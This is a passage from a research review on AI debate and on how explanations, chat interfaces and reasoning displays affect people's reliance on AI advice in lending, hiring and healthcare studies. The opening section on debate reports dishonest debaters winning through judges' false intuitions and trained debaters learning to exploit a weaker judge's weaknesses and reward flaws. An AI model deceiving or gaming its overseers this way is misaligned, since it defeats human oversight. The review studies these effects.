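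Some conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence rather than one decisive step. A loan officer, for example, may refuse an applicant because of several small signs, none of them sufficient alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but aren't sure that it works in general.

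### Judges swayed by style

A debater could also win by being more appealing than its opponent. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and that the order of the answers influenced them. The judges also sometimes believed quotations that the program hadn't verified. The researchers limited the length of arguments and ran each debate with the answers in both orders. Human judges were less sensitive to order. In Michael and colleagues' debates, rhetoric or style won over the judge in only 8% of the mistaken judgments, while in 29% a dishonest debater appealed to the judge's false intuition.

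These debaters had not spent thousands of rounds learning what a particular judge likes, as debaters in training would. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026 that give mixed evidence about such training. In one, training against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback.

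Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, so that one person's bias matters less. When Carro and colleagues combined individual human judgments into majority votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### The merits of an answer

A judge who follows the loan debate learns why "no" is the right answer, but not how either model arrived at its arguments. In Khan and colleagues' main trials, the researchers assigned each answer to a copy of the same model, so the case for an answer couldn't be a report of why the model believed it. The debaters could also work out what to say in a private space that the judge never saw. The researchers scored judges on choosing the right answer, which doesn't measure whether a judge could predict what the same model would say about the next agreement.

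The debaters could instead argue about a computation, such as whether the bank's model refused an applicant because of her address. They could rerun the bank's model with only the address changed, which would produce evidence that neither debater could fake. The judge would then learn something about the bank's model, but still nothing about the debaters.

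## Effects on people's understanding and decisions

Trials of debate measure people's decisions but not their understanding of the models. Many other studies of explanation record how well people say they understand a system or how much they say they trust it, without checking whether they then make better decisions.

### Four outcomes that come apart

After a loan officer chats with a bank's system about its advice, she may feel that she understands the system (felt understanding), whether or not she can predict what it will advise next (tested understanding). She may also trust it more, and she may approve better or worse loans (decision quality). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice.

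People can feel that an explanation helps them understand how an AI reached its answer even when it isn't a report of what the AI did. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people with a high-school education judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. One group read the reasoning trace R1 had written before answering, and another read a justification written afterwards by a separate model, DeepSeek V3. V3 had played no part in solving the problems, so it couldn't report how R1 had solved them. In 83% of cases, people who read the justification said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace.

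Some studies collect only such ratings. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 older adults watched storyboards of a voice assistant explaining its reminders and emergency alerts, and rated the explanations more favourably when the assistant had an agreeable manner. This is useful for designing an assistant people will want to keep using, but nobody had to act on an alert, so the ratings don't show whether agreeable explanations led to better or worse reactions.

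### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and one's own judgment when the advice is wrong. To measure it, researchers have a person decide alone, show her the advice, and let her decide again. If she agreed with the AI from the start, they can't tell whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that count only the cases where her first choice and the advice differ and one of them is right:

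$$\text{adopting correct advice} = \frac{\text{wrong first choices she changed to the correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first choices followed by correct advice}}$$

$$\text{keeping a correct choice} = \frac{\text{correct first choices she kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all correct first choices followed by wrong advice}}$$

(The literature calls them relative AI reliance, or RAIR, and relative self-reliance, or RSR.)

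Suppose the loan officer assesses ten applicants. She and the AI agree on three and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other seven, where the AI is right four times and she is right three times. She takes the AI's advice in three of the four cases where it is right, a rate of 0.75. She keeps her own choice in one of the three cases where she is right, a rate of 0.33. Following the advice corrected three of her decisions and made two wrong, a net gain of one correct decision.

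| How she treats disagreements | Adopts correct advice | Keeps a correct choice | Right decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6 |
| As in the example | 0.75 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Always switches | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone wouldn't show that she had used some judgment. Her judgment didn't raise her score, since the AI alone would also have got seven right. The AI is right in four of the seven disagreements, so if she can't tell good advice from bad, she does best by switching every time. A good explanation would help her tell the difference and bring her results closer to the last row.

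These measures don't cover cases where she and the AI make the same mistake, so an explanation that revealed a shared mistake would improve her decision without improving either score.

### One model, five interfaces

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most detailed test of whether conversation helps. The researchers asked 306 people to use eleven features, such as income and credit history, to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person assessed ten applicants, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers picked the applicants so that the AI was right about seven of them. In a pilot study, people without advice were right about 60% of the time.

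One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to an application. A third got the same explanations by choosing from fixed questions in a chat. A fourth used a version of that chat that steered them towards the features they had said mattered most in their own first decision. The fifth could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation method and put the result into words.

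| What people saw besides the advice | Correct final decisions | Adopted correct advice | Kept a correct choice | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Chat with fixed questions | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Chat steered to their own criteria | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

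Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone. People who talked to the language-model agent took almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice, and were about as accurate.

All four groups with explanations were significantly less likely than the first group to keep a correct choice, and the agent's users were significantly less likely to do so than the dashboard's users. Only the chat with fixed questions made people significantly more likely to adopt correct advice. At face value, the agent's users gave up their choice 89% of the time when it was right and only 48% of the time when it was wrong.

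The exact values deserve some caution. Without explanations, people gave way in 35% of one kind of case and 43% of the other, yet their reported overall rate is 31%, lower than both. This can happen when individual scores are averaged and each person faces only a few relevant cases. The figures for keeping a correct choice depend on the only three applicants the AI got wrong, two of whom the researchers deliberately chose because the AI was highly confident about them. He and colleagues added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan.

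People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats, and in the results He and colleagues report no support for their hypothesis about understanding. Trust was higher on one of three scales, but only compared with no explanation. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can bring about better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

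They also tested understanding by comparing the three features each person named as most important to their own decisions with the model's ranking according to SHAP. The agent's users scored significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations, although they had called up SHAP more often than the users of the scripted chats. The test is indirect, because someone who knew that the model relied heavily on credit history, but thought it shouldn't, would have scored badly.

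### Explanations compared with plain advice

Researchers had seen the same pattern before chatbots could hold such conversations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions in tasks where the AI was much better than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone spotted 87%, so the easiest way to improve the decisions would have been to let the AI make them by itself.

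Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. To make this more likely, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On every task, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly over showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

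Later studies mostly agree. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people better at adopting correct advice than feature-based ones did, but worse at keeping a correct choice than no explanation did. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was accurate. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and didn't improve average accuracy. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

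A more favourable result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise the share of cases in which they rely on it appropriately. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

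People are somewhat selective about which AI answers they accept, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. The difference was significant, but they still gave up about a third of their correct choices.

### Conversation or dashboard in healthcare

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a chat and a dashboard that explained the same decision tree for predicting heart disease. Both offered feature attributions, counterfactuals and a way to test changes. Participants with healthcare backgrounds used both interfaces, in varying order, and answered similar questions about different patients. The analysis included only five of the ten recruits because the others' responses showed signs of AI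 assistance or other misuse.

The chat scored higher than the other interface on felt understanding, with a median advantage of two points on a five-point scale, and it also scored higher on ease of use and clarity. Median trust was the same for both. The one participant with substantial clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally.

The chat also did better on one test of understanding, in which people had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed that ranking next to the patient's own. A chatbot can cause the same confusion by choosing the wrong tool.

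But the chat also led one participant, when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, to say it was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who believes this might judge the predictions by Gemini's general reputation, but they come from a small decision tree that is right about 80% of the time.

All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces. Barbu and colleagues rightly treat the study as exploratory because it had so few participants. It also doesn't show whether either interface would improve medical decisions, because nobody had to diagnose a patient or decide whether to accept a prediction.

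### Showing a chatbot's reasoning

Many chatbots now display some reasoning before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such displays affect people who want help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Their 234 participants described a problem to a chatbot and received brief advice. For two of the three groups, a panel first showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds.

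The text in the panel was a statement of good intentions, which a language model had written on request. One version promised empathy and the other promised expert guidance based on evidence. The instructions for producing the advice itself were the same for everyone. Even so, people who saw the expert version gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 on a scale of "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 from people who saw no thinking. (Three of the scale's four items ask whether the chatbot understood the person. None asks whether the person understood the chatbot.)

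One participant said the panel had confirmed that the chatbot's "information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the panel contained only a stated intention to use such sources. Cox and colleagues did not test what people understood or whether they followed the advice, so the study shows only that a few reassuring sentences can raise trust even when they give no evidence about the advice that follows.

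Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured people's decisions and used reasoning from an actual model. In their experiment, 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether candidates would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the other two. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

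As in the loan study, everyone decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short version of the reasoning, and a third saw a long version that considered three lines of thought.

| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the person knew about personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
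| Gain in accuracy from knowing about personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group used their extra knowledge, but those who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to it more and gained less. Part of the smaller gain may come from the first half of the experiment, when the AI was the better judge and people who deferred to it did slightly better, leaving them less room to improve. Still, agreement rose by about four points at the stage when people knew something important that the AI did not, which is hard to justify on any view of appropriate reliance.

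### Why people give way

He and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A loan officer who has seen a chart, tried a change and read a clear summary has learned a few facts about how the model reached its output, but none about whether that output is right. She may still feel that she has examined the model's judgment, and so accept its advice with more confidence than those facts justify.

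This fits the finding that people who rated their own understanding more highly agreed with the AI more often and kept fewer correct choices. But the study didn't measure the illusion itself. Participants who were inclined to trust automation in general also reported better understanding and switched more readily, so a trusting disposition could produce the same pattern. A direct test would compare people's ratings of their understanding with how well they then predict the model's next few decisions. Hong and Roth's study came close to this. With explanations, volunteers' confidence rose by more than a third, but their predictions barely improved.

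Palod and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can mislead people by being pleasant to read. When people found R1's reasoning trace helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so confusion was a useful warning, which people can lose when they read a smooth justification written after the fact.

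People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with a model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that people who trusted the model more noticed fewer errors. The length of the reasoning seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues found that long and short reasoning were almost equally persuasive, although they had expected long reasoning to persuade people more. People may be persuaded by seeing a system reason at all.

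Some deference is sensible. In the loan study, the AI was more accurate than the average participant, and nobody could check which of its recommendations were wrong. As the ten-applicant example showed, people in that position do best by always switching to the AI's recommendation, even though they then score zero for keeping a correct choice. Low scores on that measure therefore don't prove that people were fooled. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the explanations didn't make people better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

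### Deciding first

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting advice without thought. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance in this way in 2021, according to He and colleagues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that the benefit requires extra effort.

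In both the loan study and the hiring study, deciding before seeing the AI's advice was not enough to stop explanations from making people more deferential. Deciding first may still have helped them keep more of their correct choices, but neither study can show this, because all participants decided first.

### Evidence for and against

Another remedy is to give people reasons against the AI's answer as well as for it. The steered chat designed by He and colleagues was based on this idea, and it did no better than the ordinary chat on trust or appropriate reliance. But it was a weak version of the idea, because it showed people how the features they cared about affected the model's output and didn't argue that the output was wrong.

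In a pilot study on beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting words that supported the AI's verdict and words that supported the opposite one reduced over-reliance, compared with highlighting only the words that supported the AI's. But people did slightly worse overall when they saw both sets of words. In the main study, the researchers showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

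Palod and colleagues had a language model write full arguments on both sides. Each of their 125 participants saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people read with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
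| A justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who read the full reasoning trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who read nothing, but they accepted many more right ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments for and against, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4%. These results contradict the paper's abstract, according to which only arguments for and against helped people to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and reasoning traces increased acceptance of both.

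The two-sided arguments led to the fewest wrong acceptances. This matches the trials in which a critic helped judges mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong solutions. It matters most where a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

### Answers that are easy to check

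The third remedy is to give explanations that make the AI's answer quick to verify, because people fail to notice when the AI is wrong. They then don't have to decide whether to trust the answer. For example, a loan officer has no way to check "Credit history adds 0.25 to her risk," but can check "She missed payments in March and June" against the bank statements in a minute, and then judge whether two missed payments justify a refusal.

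People seem to want to see the evidence behind an AI's answers. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants said they were more confident in answers when they could see the underlying data, and some thought a chatbot risked sounding plausible without any grounds. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI less tended to use the evidence, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. This is only an association, and it may be that sceptical people are more likely to look at evidence.

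Palod and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. But because citations can also increase trust when they barely support the claim, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns, a link helps only if the person follows it and reads the source.

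*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that the formats people preferred for presenting an LLM's reasoning did not help them verify answers, and that they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. Developers who choose a format by asking users which they like could therefore make mistakes harder to catch.

Reducing over-reliance can also lead people to reject good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and others in which several remedies made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not improve appropriate reliance overall. A loan officer who becomes suspicious of all advice will stick with her own choice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

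All these remedies change what the person receives from the system. In the hiring study, people had information that the AI lacked, but no way to give it to the AI. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users interrupt the AI's reasoning to ask whether it has considered a particular factor, or having the AI ask users what they know before it makes a recommendation. They add that users would first have to realise that they have information the AI lacks, and be able to put it into words.
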